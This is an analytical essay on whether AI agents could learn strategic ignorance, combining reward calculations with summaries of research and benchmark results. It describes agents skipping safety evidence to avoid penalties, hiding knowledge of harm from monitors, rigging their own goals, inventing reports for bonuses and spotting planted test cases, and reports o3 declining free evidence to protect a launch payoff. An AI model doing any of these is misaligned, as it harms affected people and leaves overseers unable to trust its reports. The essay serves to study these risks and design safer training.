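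Maria could also evade the answer by choosing when to stop planning. She might plan until she finds a reason to keep her usual order, then decide that more planning isn't worthwhile. If her first calculations favour the new order, she might keep checking them, hoping to find a mistake. Each decision could look reasonable by itself. The bias would show only over many evenings, if she regularly stopped sooner after a welcome result than after an equally well-supported unwelcome one.

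## Could an AI agent learn to avoid morally relevant inquiry?

Maria avoids planning because she dreads the answer, and most explanations of the dictators' ignorance also involve feelings, such as guilt or a wish to think well of oneself. An AI agent could learn to avoid the same kind of information without any such feelings if its training penalized harm it knew about more than harm it didn't.

### A reward that makes ignorance pay

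Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train an AI agent to buy parts. The agent tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually comes to favour those that earned more. Buying from supplier A earns a reward of 6, but there is a probability *p* that A is dumping toxic waste in a river, in which case the purchase does harm. Buying from supplier B earns 5 and harms nobody. Before ordering, the agent can read an audit report that shows whether A is dumping waste. Reading it reduces the reward by *d*, to account for the time and computing power it takes. In tests of AI agents, choosing to obtain such optional evidence is called "inspection". The company can also subtract a penalty *P*, greater than 1, for harm, so an agent that is certain to be penalised for choosing A does better with B.

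Suppose first that the company penalises only known harm, which means buying from A after reading that A is dumping waste. An agent that reads the report will buy from B if A is dumping and from A if not, and will get 6 − *p* − *d* on average. An agent that buys from A without reading always gets 6. So the agent never reads the report, even if reading is free, because reading can only lead it to switch to B, which earns it less.

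If the company instead penalises all harm, buying from A without reading yields 6 − *pP* on average. Reading still yields 6 − *p* − *d*. It is now the best choice if two conditions hold:

- *p*(*P* − 1) exceeds *d*, so that reading beats buying from A blind;
- 1 − *p* exceeds *d*, so that reading beats simply buying from B.

A third rule keeps the penalty for known harm and adds a charge, *k*, for buying from A without reading the report. Buying blind then yields 6 − *k*, so the agent will prefer to read if *k* exceeds *p* + *d*. Here are the average rewards if *p* = 0.5, *P* = 3, *d* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.8:

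| What the agent does | Penalty for known harm only | Penalty for all harm | Penalty for known harm, plus a charge for not reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, then buys from A only if A is clean | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Buys from A without reading | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Buys from B without reading | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

An agent that reads the report never does harm, so it earns the same reward under every rule. The rules change only the reward for buying without reading. When the company penalises only known harm, reading even a free report would lower the agent's reward by 0.5 per order, which matches the fifty cents that a strict rule-follower loses by looking in the 2007 dictator game.

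The agent can learn to avoid the report without working any of this out. Early in training, it will sometimes read the report and sometimes not. Under the first rule, orders placed after reading earn 5.3 on average and orders placed without reading earn 6, so training makes reading rarer until it stops. The finished agent may just have a habit of ordering without reading, with no notion that the report is unwelcome. To an onlooker, this would resemble the carelessness of people who hurry past the button.

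The habit would depend, though, on whether reading the report could rule out a purchase or allow one. If the company forbade buying from A until the report had cleared it, an agent that didn't read the report could only buy from B, earning 5. Reading it would earn 5.3, so the agent would learn to read. The second check for evasion in the previous section tests for this difference by seeing whether an agent skips a report that can only rule out a purchase but reads the same report, at the same price, when it can allow one.

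### Reasoning that can only bring bad news

An agent may have all the relevant facts and still need to work out what they imply. Suppose there is no audit report, but the agent has A's production and disposal records, and comparing them would show whether A is dumping waste. If the company applies the penalty only when the agent's written reasoning concludes that A is dumping, the comparison has the same effect as the report. By the earlier formula for the value of a computation, the comparison is worth −*p* − *d*, or −0.7 with the numbers above.

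The same reward could also bias when the agent stops thinking. Suppose it has made a quick comparison and could make a more careful one that is always right, again at a cost of 0.2. There is a 30% chance that the careful comparison would reverse the first result. It would then be worth the following amounts:

| Result of the quick comparison | Penalty for known harm only | Penalty for all harm |
|---|---|---|
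| A seems clean | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| A seems to be dumping | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An agent that loses reward for all harm benefits from double-checking both good and bad news, especially good news. An agent that loses reward only for harm it knows about would accept good news immediately and double-check bad news, as Maria might when she dreads the rude client.

An agent could learn to avoid a line of thought without knowing where it would lead. If training linked an early cue, such as a file named "disposal records", to a lower reward, the agent could learn to turn away when it encountered that cue.

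### What formal work says about these incentives

Good's theorem, which implies that an agent can't do better by refusing free information, doesn't apply to the purchasing agent because reading the report changes the agent's reward for buying from A. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes this point precise with causal influence diagrams, which are networks of arrows showing what affects what, with separate nodes for chance events, the agent's decision and its utility. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent observes that variable before deciding. A variable has value of information if adding this arrow raises the highest expected utility the agent can achieve. In one of the paper's examples, a program that predicts students' university grades benefits from information about a student's high school but not about their gender, because gender is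 assumed not to affect grades.

In these diagrams, adding an arrow into the decision gives the agent information before it chooses but doesn't change its utility function. Good's theorem therefore applies, and the value of information is never negative. If reading the report lowers the purchasing agent's reward, the reward must depend directly on whether the agent reads it.

We can show this dependence in a diagram by treating the agent's whole plan, including whether to read, as one decision and adding a node for the record of what the agent knew. One arrow runs from the plan to the record and another from the record to the reward. An agent with an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable can affect its reward by controlling that variable. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can have this incentive only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through the variable to its reward.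 The purchasing agent can gain by controlling the record of what it knew.

The paper illustrates how to remove such an incentive with a program that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The program may earn more by changing users' opinions, since a more emotional user may be easier to predict. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing opinions would no longer affect its reward. Similarly, if the purchasing agent is penalised for all harm, recorded or not, the record no longer affects its penalty. The diagrams show which incentives are possible but not how strong they are, and drawing them requires the designer to know what affects what.

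Learning something can also change an agent's goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what their goal should be while already pursuing it. In the paper's simulation, an agent moves around a small grid that contains some money, a stethoscope, a mother and a father. Reaching the money earns a reward of 10 if the agent should become a banker, and reaching the stethoscope earns 1 if it should become a doctor. Each step subtracts 0.1. The agent learns which career is correct by visiting either parent, and until then its reward is an equal mixture of the banker and doctor rewards.

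In one version, both parents would always say "doctor". An agent that asks the nearer parent and then fetches the stethoscope gets 0.7. If it goes straight to the money without asking, its reward under the mixture is half of 10, less 0.1 for the step, or 4.9, so it learns not to ask. Judged by the answer either parent would have given, the agent gets only −0.1, and it could have got 0.9 by going straight to the stethoscope.

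In another version, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The agent now makes a detour to ask the mother before it collects the money, although it has learned from earlier rounds what she will say. The detour lowers its reward by 0.4, but the money is worth the full 10 only if she has answered. So the same kind of agent that avoids a question when the answer would restrict it will go out of its way to ask when the answer would permit the choice with the highest reward.

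Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process "riggable", because the agent's own actions influence, on average, which goal it ends up with. A purchasing agent could have the same problem if the company judged it only by the instructions it had received. If a client might say "don't buy from polluters", the agent would score better by not asking whether there was anything it should avoid.

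### Penalties based on what the agent's record shows

A company could unintentionally penalise an agent only for harm it knew about. If the harm is a polluted river that nobody connects to the order, the people or programs that grade the agent can judge it only by the files it opened, the reasoning it wrote and the order it placed. That record is plainly bad if the agent read about the dumping and bought from A anyway, but it looks like an ordinary purchase if the agent never opened the report. It may also seem unfair to penalise an agent for something it didn't know, which is a good reason for leniency when the agent had no way to find out, but not when the report was available.

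Most companies would discover some of the harm their agent did in ignorance. Suppose the company penalises all the harm the agent does knowingly, and discovers and penalises a share *q* of the harm it does in ignorance. Buying without reading then yields 6 − *qpP*, so the agent reads if *qpP* exceeds *p* + *d*. With the numbers above, the agent reads only if *q* is more than about 47%, so it will buy without reading if the company discovers only a third of the harm.

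A higher penalty would lower this threshold, but rare detection can make the required penalty very high. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that hands out wristbands at a concert to people old enough to drink. It can ask for identification, which lowers its reward by 1, or judge by appearance, which is right two times in three. Humans check 1% of the people whose identification the robot didn't ask for, and the robot loses 1 if they find a mistake. Judging by appearance therefore lowers its reward by 1/3 × 1/100 = 1/300 on average, so it never asks for identification. It would ask only if the penalty were more than 300 times the loss from asking.

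At this stage the robot avoids checks only because they aren't free. This changes when it also works at the bar, where it earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without. It now gives everyone a wristband. It would avoid even a free check, because turning away an underage customer loses it 0.98 on average (a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 1). The wristband was supposed to be evidence of the customer's age, but the robot's reward depends on the wristband and the robot decides who gets one.

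Armstrong and O'Rourke propose rewarding the robot according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot always checked identification. This removes the incentive to corrupt the record, and the robot then serves only people it believes to be old enough. On their numbers, however, it still relies on appearance, because asking for identification carries a penalty of 1 and would improve its expected reward by only about 1/3 before that penalty. A third of the customers it serves would be underage.

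Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment that penalised a language model during training only for harm it knew about, then measured how often it checked for harm. The closest evidence concerns how models reason. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found that when models are trained with rewards that conflict with rules they receive later, they tend to justify breaking the rules and play down the harm. Howe and Carroll also cite a finding by Baker and colleagues that models can learn to obscure their reasoning when trainers penalise its content. So a penalty for written evidence of knowledge could produce agents that hide what they know about harm, as well as agents that avoid finding out.

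The purchasing agent would earn slightly more by staying ignorant than by concealing what it knew. If it read the report, still bought from A and left the dumping out of its written reasoning, it would earn at most 5.8, because it would have paid for a report it didn't use. Concealment becomes more attractive when the agent has to read the information anyway or comes across it by accident.

### Pressure to reason briefly

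Long chains of reasoning are slow and expensive, so developers train models to shorten them. The 2025 survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* describes length penalties as a primary way to do this in reinforcement learning. In the purchasing example, such a penalty raises *d*.

If the company penalises all harm, pressure to be brief (a higher *d*) can make the agent either more cautious or more harmful, and it is most dangerous when harm is fairly unlikely. If there is a 50% chance that A is dumping waste, raising *d* from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the reward for reading to 4.9, so the agent switches to B without reading, which is wasteful but harmless. If the chance is only 20%, buying from A without reading yields 5.4. Raising *d* from 0.2 to 0.5 then lowers the reward for reading from 5.6 to 5.3, so the agent buys from A without reading and does harm in one order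 out of five.

This agent is saving effort, as a busy person does, and would read a report if doing so carried no penalty. It would be more troubling if developers applied the length penalty mainly to tasks such as mathematics, where thinking about harm never improves the answer. In those tasks, every sentence about who might get hurt would lower the model's score. The model might learn to leave such thoughts out, and then do so in tasks where they matter.

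The survey describes penalties designed to protect useful reasoning. Some are more lenient when a question is hard enough to need a long answer, and others adjust to how often the model is right. Neither kind would necessarily protect a moral check, because a model can easily work out how to carry out an order even when it is hard to tell whether anyone should.

Research on length penalties shows that shortening a model's output too much is risky, but it mostly measures whether answers are correct. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that with too strong a penalty, accuracy on mathematics problems collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trains a small model to reason within a set length, using a reward that combines a length penalty with another model's judgement of whether the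 answer is safe. This resembles the rule that penalises all harm, because an unsafe answer lowers the reward even if the reasoning never mentions harm.

No published study appears to test whether models drop moral considerations sooner than other reasoning when they have to be brief. However, Tafveez (2026) found in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* that charging models for evidence sharply reduces how often they look for it. In that test, the penalty for failure was the same whether or not the model had looked.

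More reasoning does not necessarily make a model safer. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) examines how training on worked examples of reasoning can weaken a model's existing safety behaviour, even when the examples contain nothing harmful.

### Human examples and human raters

Language models learn partly by imitating people and partly from people's ratings of their answers, and both could pass on human habits of ignorance. In the experiments that Vu and colleagues combined, 40% of participants did not look at the information about how their choices affected others, so a model trained to copy those participants exactly would skip it equally often. The model would presumably copy careless clicking along with strategic avoidance, since the two look the same in the data.

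Examples from conscientious people could also teach a model not to check how its choices affect others. An experienced buyer who already knows which suppliers are clean can order from A without opening the report. If the training data contain only such buyers' orders, a model will learn to skip the report without gaining the knowledge that made skipping it safe.

Human raters could have a similar effect if they are lenient about ignorance. In the studies that Kirfel and colleagues review, people blamed the wilfully ignorant less than those who knew. Suppose raters give harm done in ignorance a share *q* of the penalty they give known harm. By the earlier calculation, the purchasing agent will read only if *q* is more than about 47%. It would keep reading if raters halved the penalty, but would stop if they cut it to a third. People's moral judgements don't translate directly into a value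 of *q*, so it is uncertain whether real raters would be above or below 47%.

No study seems to have trained a model on examples or ratings that excuse ignorance and then measured whether it inspects. The nearest work shows that examples can teach a model to inspect. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) had AI agents play a game in which each had several options, one of them secretly unsafe. An agent could either earn a small reward or pay to discover which of its partner's options was unsafe, and then warn the partner.

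Before training, the small model Qwen3-0.6B paid to look in 0.4% of cases. After imitating scripted examples of looking and warning, it did so in about 75%. But the information reached its partner in only 6% of cases, so the model had learned to look without reliably learning to warn. Another small model, SmolLM3-3B, learned the whole sequence much better, and its rate of successful warnings rose from 4% to 68%. If models can learn to look from examples, they can plausibly learn not to look, but the experiment didn't test this. The scripts also included none of the excuses that people make for themselves.

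### Penalising outcomes

The most direct remedy is to penalise all harm, whatever the agent knew. This is easiest in a simulated task, where the company wrote the audit report and knows whether A is dumping waste even if the agent never reads it. In real tasks, the company could investigate a random sample of blind orders and raise the penalty in proportion. Investigating one in ten and subtracting 30 for any harm found would lower a blind buyer's reward by 0.5 × 0.1 × 30 = 1.5 on average, the same as subtracting 3 for every case of harm. But rare, very large penalties give an agent few examples to learn from.

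If an investigation can establish what the report said, the company could also penalise buying from A whenever reading the report would have revealed the dumping. Armstrong and colleagues' solution for the agent that avoids its parents is similar. They reward the agent according to what the mother would have said if it had asked, so it gains nothing by not asking. But someone must specify in advance what counts as asking and whom the agent should ask. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can change an agent's goal while it runs, the process will almost certainly be riggable.

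Rewarding good outcomes can also teach an agent to guess. Malenfant had Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, repeatedly revise its own instructions based on its scores. The pairs' success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but the share of cases in which the agents paid to look fell from 51% to 0.3%. In the tasks used for these revisions, the unsafe option always appeared the most valuable, so the new instructions told the agents to avoid the option that appeared most valuable and take the next best. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. With its original instructions, the model succeeded in 89% of the tasks without the pattern and 100% of those with the pattern reversed, mostly by looking.

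Looking had become unnecessary while the pattern held, so these agents weren't avoiding unwelcome news. But the result would be just as bad as deliberate avoidance for anyone who relied on them after conditions changed. A company that tracked only outcomes during training would have seen a perfect score.

### Requiring checks

To penalise an agent for not reading a report, as in the third column of the first table, the company only has to see whether the agent opened it, and doesn't have to discover the harm. Similarly, *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which applies the law of wilful blindness to companies' information systems, argues that a company's decision not to run an available test could itself help to show that it was wilfully blind. A record of the checks that an agent could have made but didn't would be useful for the same reason.

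The agent could get around the requirement by opening the report, ignoring it and buying from A regardless. If the company still penalises harm only when the agent's reasoning mentions the dumping, this earns the agent 5.8, compared with 5.3 for reading the report properly. If the company instead treated everything in an opened report as known, ignoring the report would earn only 6 − 0.2 − 1.5 = 4.3, but the agent would still gain by choosing a less informative report if it had a choice. A report that revealed only half the dumping would earn it 6 − 0.25 − 0.2 = 5.55. The best report for this agent is therefore the one that satisfies the requirement and reveals the least, even though the more informative report is, by the usual standard, at least as good for everyone.

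A uniform requirement also wastes effort. If there is only a 1% chance that A is dumping waste, reading prevents an average penalty of 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 but carries a penalty of 0.2 itself. A penalty of 0.8 for not reading would make the agent read anyway. The company should therefore require checks where harm is likely or serious, so somebody has to estimate the risk.

Malenfant instead rewards looking only when it is useful. His method, CREDIT, constructs sets of cases that look identical to an agent but have different hidden dangers, so the agent can't solve them all by guessing from appearances. The method then replays each case with and without looking, and gives credit only if looking leads to a better result in every version. Given instructions produced this way, the Muse agents looked, passed on the information and succeeded every time, whichever option was unsafe. They still looked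 more than they needed to. Looking improved on the best alternative in only 41% of cases under the original pattern and 7% under the reversed one. The method also requires a trainer who can replay events and knows the hidden danger in each case.

### Making checks cheap

Lowering *d* helps if the agent would lose reward for any harm it did. If *d* were zero, the agent could read every report that might change its choice. Lowering *d* doesn't help if the company penalises only known harm, because reading a report would still reduce the agent's reward by 0.5 per order even if *d* were zero.

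Whether agents find morally relevant information appears to depend heavily on convenience. *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers through the screen, sometimes put the decisive fact in an extra email that an agent didn't need for its task. Agents opened the email in at most 6% of runs and took the harmful action in more than 90%. They opened it in nine runs and stopped in eight of those. The email might have stopped a smaller share of the other runs, since agents that open extra emails may be more careful to begin with.

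A developer could therefore give the agent the information directly, much as Grossman nearly eliminated ignorance by making information the default. But *SEAM* also found that agents often reached a page containing the decisive fact and carried on. An agent that is given a fact may still not work out what it implies or act on it. And developers can supply only the facts they have thought of.

Another option is to give the information to a human supervisor and have the agent wait for approval. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an assistant that can act or defer to a human who may switch it off. Each sees only part of the situation. In this model, giving either of them better information can't lower their expected payoff, but oddly, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less often.

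### Harm that the trainer cannot see

Sometimes only the agent can discover the harm. For example, A's records may be too long for anyone at the company to read, and the damage to the river may take decades to appear. The company may intend to penalise all harm, but if it learns of harm only from the agent, it will in fact penalise only known harm, and the agent will do best by not looking.

The company could try adding a bonus *b* whenever the agent reports that A is dumping waste and buys from B instead. An agent that reads and reports honestly would then earn 5.3 + 0.5*b* on average. To beat the 6 that it gets by buying from A without reading, *b* must be more than 1.4. But an agent that reports dumping without reading anything would earn 5 + *b*, which is more than the honest agent earns unless *b* is below 0.6. So if the company can't verify the reports, any bonus large enough to make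 the agent read would let it earn even more by inventing the dumping.

The company could partly solve this by planting cases in which it knows the answer, such as fictitious suppliers whose records do or don't reveal dumping. It could then penalise both missed dumping and false reports in those cases. This would work only as long as the agent couldn't tell the planted cases from the real ones. Otherwise, training would teach it to read only the fictitious suppliers' records.

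## Do current language models avoid such information?

The purchasing agent is a hypothetical example. It shows only that a carelessly designed reward could teach an agent to leave reports unread. Researchers have run very few experiments on whether real language models do anything similar. The most direct so far is SAFE (Safety-Aware Fact-Seeking Evaluation), the benchmark in which Tafveez found that models look for evidence less when they are charged for it.

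### Inspect or skip

In each SAFE scenario, the model plays a professional who is about to launch an AI system. In one, a clinical director is launching an assistant that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The others concern fraud detection, content moderation, cybersecurity and drug discovery. Before the launch, the model can inspect evidence about the system's safety or skip it. If it inspects the evidence, it then chooses whether to halt the launch, go ahead, or go ahead with a partial fix. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed launch loses 150, and a delayed or cancelled launch earns nothing.

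Besides the field, Tafveez varied four things:

- the chance that the evidence reveals a problem (10%, 40% or 70%);
- the severity of the problem, from a mislabelled setting that affects nobody to a systematic bias against a protected group;
- the cost of inspecting (0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or a warning that asking for the evidence triggers a review that may cancel the project);
- the form of the evidence (a named report on offer, a report that may exist somewhere in the records, or just background records).

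This makes 900 scenarios, and each model faced every one five times. The models were Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 and o3 from OpenAI. Here is how often they inspected when the prompt offered a named report:

| Model | All scenarios | Negligible problem | Severe problem | 10% chance of a problem | 70% chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
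| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% | Nearly 100% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

The models differ widely. Opus 4.8 inspects almost by default, while o3 skips slightly more often than it inspects. Severity has the largest effect on how often each model inspects, and most of the change comes between low severity (slightly worse output for about 2% of cases) and medium severity (clearly worse accuracy for about 15%). The models inspect less often as the price rises, though the drop is much smaller for Opus 4.8. The form of the evidence makes little difference overall. All four models inspect slightly more often when they would have to search for a report than when the prompt offers it, so the effort of searching doesn't seem to deter them.

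### How much should the chance of a problem matter?

Tafveez stresses that the models respond only weakly to probability. Raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points, although the models nearly always explained their decisions by weighing expected costs against benefits. The paper doesn't calculate how a model that maximized only points would act, but the payoffs allow a rough benchmark.

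Let *p* be the chance of a problem and *c* the cost of inspecting, and suppose that a problem nobody finds always makes the launch fail. A model that skips then earns 100 points with probability 1 − *p* and loses 150 with probability *p*, for an average of 100 − 250*p*. A model that inspects, and halts if it finds a problem, earns 100(1 − *p*) − *c* on average. The difference is

value of inspecting = 150*p* − *c*

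| Cost of inspecting | 10% chance of a problem | 40% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 15 | 60 | 105 |
| 10 points | 5 | 50 | 95 |
| 30 points | −15 | 30 | 75 |
| 60 points | −45 | 0 | 45 |

Inspecting is worthwhile at two of the four prices when the chance is 10%, and at all four when it is 70%. A model that maximised its points would therefore inspect 50 percentage points more often at the higher probability. If we include the scenarios that threaten a review, and assume that the model inspects equally often in them at every probability, the increase is 40 percentage points. Even Sonnet 4.6, the most responsive of the four models, shows only about half of that increase.

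But this comparison is too harsh on the models because it assumes every missed problem ruins the launch. The prompts describe the two milder kinds of problem as affecting nobody or causing no direct harm. If those never make a launch fail, evidence about them has no value at any probability, and the benchmark applies to only half of the scenarios. The expected increase then falls to between 20 and 25 points. Sonnet's 21 points are within that range, and GPT-5.5's 14 and o3's 13 are not far below it, so the averages alone don't show that the models neglect probability.

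The models do depart from the benchmark by inspecting when it loses points on average. When a problem would be severe and the chance of finding it is 10%, this happens if inspection takes 30 or 60 points. These are two of the fifteen combinations of probability and points required for severe problems. Sonnet 4.6 inspected in 98% of all runs with severe problems, so it must have inspected in more than 80% of the runs where doing so lost points on average. Opus 4.8 inspected in 85% of runs where the prompt had said that any problem would be trivial, although only free inspection could be worthwhile there. Both models seem to check whenever something might be wrong, or at least badly wrong, with only moderate attention to how many points it takes. This wastes points but protects the people the system might harm.

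Part of the puzzle is that the prompts don't give the chance that a missed problem will cause a failure. If that chance is below 40%, a model that maximises points should launch even after finding the problem, so the evidence wouldn't change its choice. A model has to estimate the chance from how serious the problem sounds, so it has good reason to respond strongly to severity.

### After the models have looked

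Looking helps only if the model acts on what it finds. When they looked and found evidence that warranted a halt, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 halted every time, GPT-5.5 did so in 94% of cases, and o3, which looked least, did so in 88%.

Tafveez describes seeking evidence and responding to it as separate traits, partly because Opus 4.8 inspected the most but halted in only 53% of the cases it inspected, compared with 74% for Sonnet 4.6 and 71% for o3. Much of this difference arises because the models inspected different mixes of cases. Opus 4.8 inspected nearly everything, including trivial problems, so only about 52% of its findings warranted a halt, almost exactly the rate at which it halted. The other models skipped many of the scenarios with minor problems, so a larger share of their findings were serious.

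The partial fixes are less reassuring. Tafveez used another language model to classify the reasons that the models gave, and it classed most partial fixes by GPT-5.5 (91%), o3 (94%) and Opus 4.8 (64%) as too vague to deal with the risk, compared with 20% of those by Sonnet 4.6. In one case, GPT-5.5 said that a partial fix would reduce the known risk but did not say what the fix would be. These percentages are approximate, because one of the two people who checked a sample of the labels agreed with the classifier only 68% of the time. They still suggest that requiring agents to open reports would not ensure that they act on them properly.

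### Is it the price or the duty?

A model might skip evidence because it is expensive or because finding a problem would oblige the model to do something about it. Only the second reason resembles strategic ignorance. To separate them, Tafveez ran a further experiment with 50 scenarios, some of them chosen because models had tended to skip in them before. The models could review background records, either for free or for 60 points. The prompt also described what would follow if they found a problem, in one of three ways:

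- they could use the information however they liked;
- they would have to deal with the problem before launch, which "may delay or cancel the project";
- they would have to deal with the problem before launch, with no mention of delay or cancellation.

| What the prompt said about inspecting | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
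| Free, duty with possible delay or cancellation | 100% | 90% | 100% | 40% |
| 60 points, no duty | 72% | 32% | 33% | 18% |

Every model looked every time when looking was free and created no duty. Adding only a price cut inspection by 28 to 82 percentage points. Adding only the duty had no effect on Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, reduced inspection slightly for Sonnet 4.6, and reduced it sharply for o3. When Tafveez kept the duty but dropped the sentence about delay or cancellation, o3's inspection rate recovered most of the way, to 86%, and Sonnet 4.6's rose to 96%.

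When looking meant losing 60 points, adding a duty made two of the models look more often. GPT-5.5's rate of looking rose from 33% to 55% with the threat of cancellation and to 47% without it. Opus 4.8's rose from 72% to 96% and 92%, respectively. If these models disliked knowing, the duty should have made them look less often. Tafveez suggests that mentioning duties makes the review seem like part of the procedure rather than optional. The models may also have taken a formal duty as a sign that problems in the records would be serious.

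Tafveez concludes from these results that models skip evidence mainly because checking takes points and because of threats to the payoff from launching, not because they prefer ignorance. The results support this conclusion well for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. When checking takes 60 points, even a severe problem is worth checking for only if its chance exceeds 40%, by the benchmark above, so a model that skips the check may be saving points. An evasive model would also decline to look when looking took no points, and these two models never did so in this experiment.

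The main experiment had similar results. When requesting the report would trigger a review that might cancel the project, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 inspected almost every time, and o3 inspected more often than it did under the larger point deductions. These scenarios seem to deduct no points for inspecting, which makes them closer to free inspection than to a deduction above 60 and may explain why o3 inspected more often despite the threat.

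### Is o3 an exception?

Tafveez treats o3 as a partial exception. In a follow-up test that removed the duty from scenarios the models had skipped, o3 inspected in 16 of 25 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for Sonnet 4.6 and none of 23 for GPT-5.5. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is not very informative, though, because GPT-5.5 always inspected when it could do so without losing points. The cases it skipped must have been ones where inspecting meant losing 60 points, and that loss still applied after the duty was removed.

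A better reason to take o3's behavior seriously is that avoiding information to protect a payoff is hard to separate from avoiding it out of a dislike of knowing. Dictators who avoid the payoff table are also protecting a payoff, and they would have no reason to stay ignorant if knowing had no downside for them. Like Rabin's rule-follower, o3 declined free evidence that might have made it lose something it wanted, doing so in 60% of runs when a discovery might have delayed or cancelled the launch. This fits the definition of strategic ignorance fairly well, even if the motive was points rather than comfort.

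Skipping the records was not necessarily a moral failing, however. Suppose the only problem they might reveal was a minor one that would never make the launch fail. If o3 found it, o3 would have to fix it before launching, perhaps losing 100 points to prevent very little harm. By skipping the records, o3 could avoid an overly strict rule. Skipping them would be much worse if the problem might seriously affect users. Tafveez's rates for this experiment combine different levels of severity, so we can't tell from them how often o3 skipped the records in each case.

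The experiment also doesn't isolate the dislike of knowing. Even in the version that doesn't mention delay, the prompt states that a delayed launch earns nothing, so a duty to fix problems before launch still threatens the payoff. In that version, o3 declined free records in 14% of runs, which may reflect the same concern for points. In SAFE, the model is allowed to launch from the start, so the evidence can only hinder the launch. A moral motive would be easier to detect if the evidence could also release the model from a restriction, as in the earlier test for evasion.

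### Reasons that leave things out

The classifier labeled none of the models' skips as strategic ignorance. It had to apply that label if a model presented not knowing as an advantage in itself, for example because a discovery would make the model responsible for a delay. It checked for strategic ignorance before any other reason for skipping, so a more common reason could not have displaced it. Two people coded a sample of 90 explanations, and each agreed with the classifier more than 92% of the time, but nearly all of the explanations fell into one category, which makes agreement easy.

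Some of Grossman and van der Weele's ignorant participants did admit to such motives. But a model's silence on the point is weak evidence, because its stated reasons can omit what changed its decision. Tafveez showed this by altering one feature of a scenario at a time and asking again:

| Change to a scenario the model had skipped | Cases in which the model now inspected | New explanations that mentioned the change |
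|---|---|---|
| Inspection became free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| The possible problem became more severe | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| A possible report replaced vague background records | 48–80% | 20–68% |

The ranges cover the four models. Replacing the background records with a possible report gave no new information about how likely or serious a problem was, yet it changed about half or more of the decisions, and the models often didn't mention it. They also often left out the removal of a duty. By contrast, when the probability rose to 70%, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the rise in at least 92% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

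Tafveez picked these cases because a change was likely to matter in them, so the percentages show that a feature can change a decision, not how often it does. Models mostly skip the report when the possible problem is minor, and a higher chance of a minor problem is a poor reason to pay for one. A model that mentions the higher probability and still declines may therefore be reasoning sensibly.

### How far the results extend

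SAFE is a single-author study that other researchers have not yet repeated. It covers four models from two companies, both of which have since released newer ones. The severe problem, discrimination against a protected group, differs from the milder ones in more than severity because it also creates legal risks. A model might inspect for discrimination because it has learned to be careful about it, not because it has estimated the harm.

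The most important limit of SAFE is that its prompt tells the model that evidence exists or might exist, lists the costs and chances, and asks it to decide whether to inspect. People also look far more often when they are required to decide whether to look. An agent at work has to notice for itself that something is worth checking, which the agents in *SEAM* rarely did. The two tests use different tasks and models, so the difference in their results may have several causes, but high inspection rates in SAFE don't guarantee that a model will look when nobody raises the question.

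Ignorance is also of little use as an excuse in SAFE. A failed launch loses 150 points whether or not the model has looked, so the scoring resembles the reward rule that penalises all harm. A model that looked reliably under that rule might stop looking if only known harm were penalised. A test for moral wiggle room needs a situation in which a model can gain at someone else's expense and not knowing about the harm makes this easier to justify.

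### Putting a language model in the 2007 game

*Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image* (Hua, 2026) describes a planned test of a language model in one such situation, the dictator game. The plan is in a public registry, where researchers record their predictions before they have results so that they can't adjust them afterwards. The model will play three main versions of the game: full information, hidden information and the self/self control.

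Hua also varies the instructions. The model receives one of six sets, none of which says whether to reveal the hidden payoffs:

- complete the task exactly as written;
- choose the option that pays the decision-maker most;
- choose the option that best fits common norms of fairness;
- bear in mind that several norms may apply and that it may be unclear which;
- assume that observers will judge the choice for fairness and blame;
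- do the same after seeing how people judged informed and uninformed choices.

Hua predicts that the model will show no moral wiggle room, reasoning that it has no emotions, identity or moral self-image to protect. Evidence of wiggle room would require the model both to reveal the payoffs less often in the dictator game than in the self/self control, and to choose selfishly more often when the payoffs were hidden than when it saw them from the start.

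It is sensible to require both conditions. A model told to maximise its own pay has no use for the recipient's payoffs, but it would gain by looking in the self/self control. It would therefore look less in the dictator game out of indifference rather than avoidance. It would correctly fail the second condition, because it would take the larger payment with or without the information.

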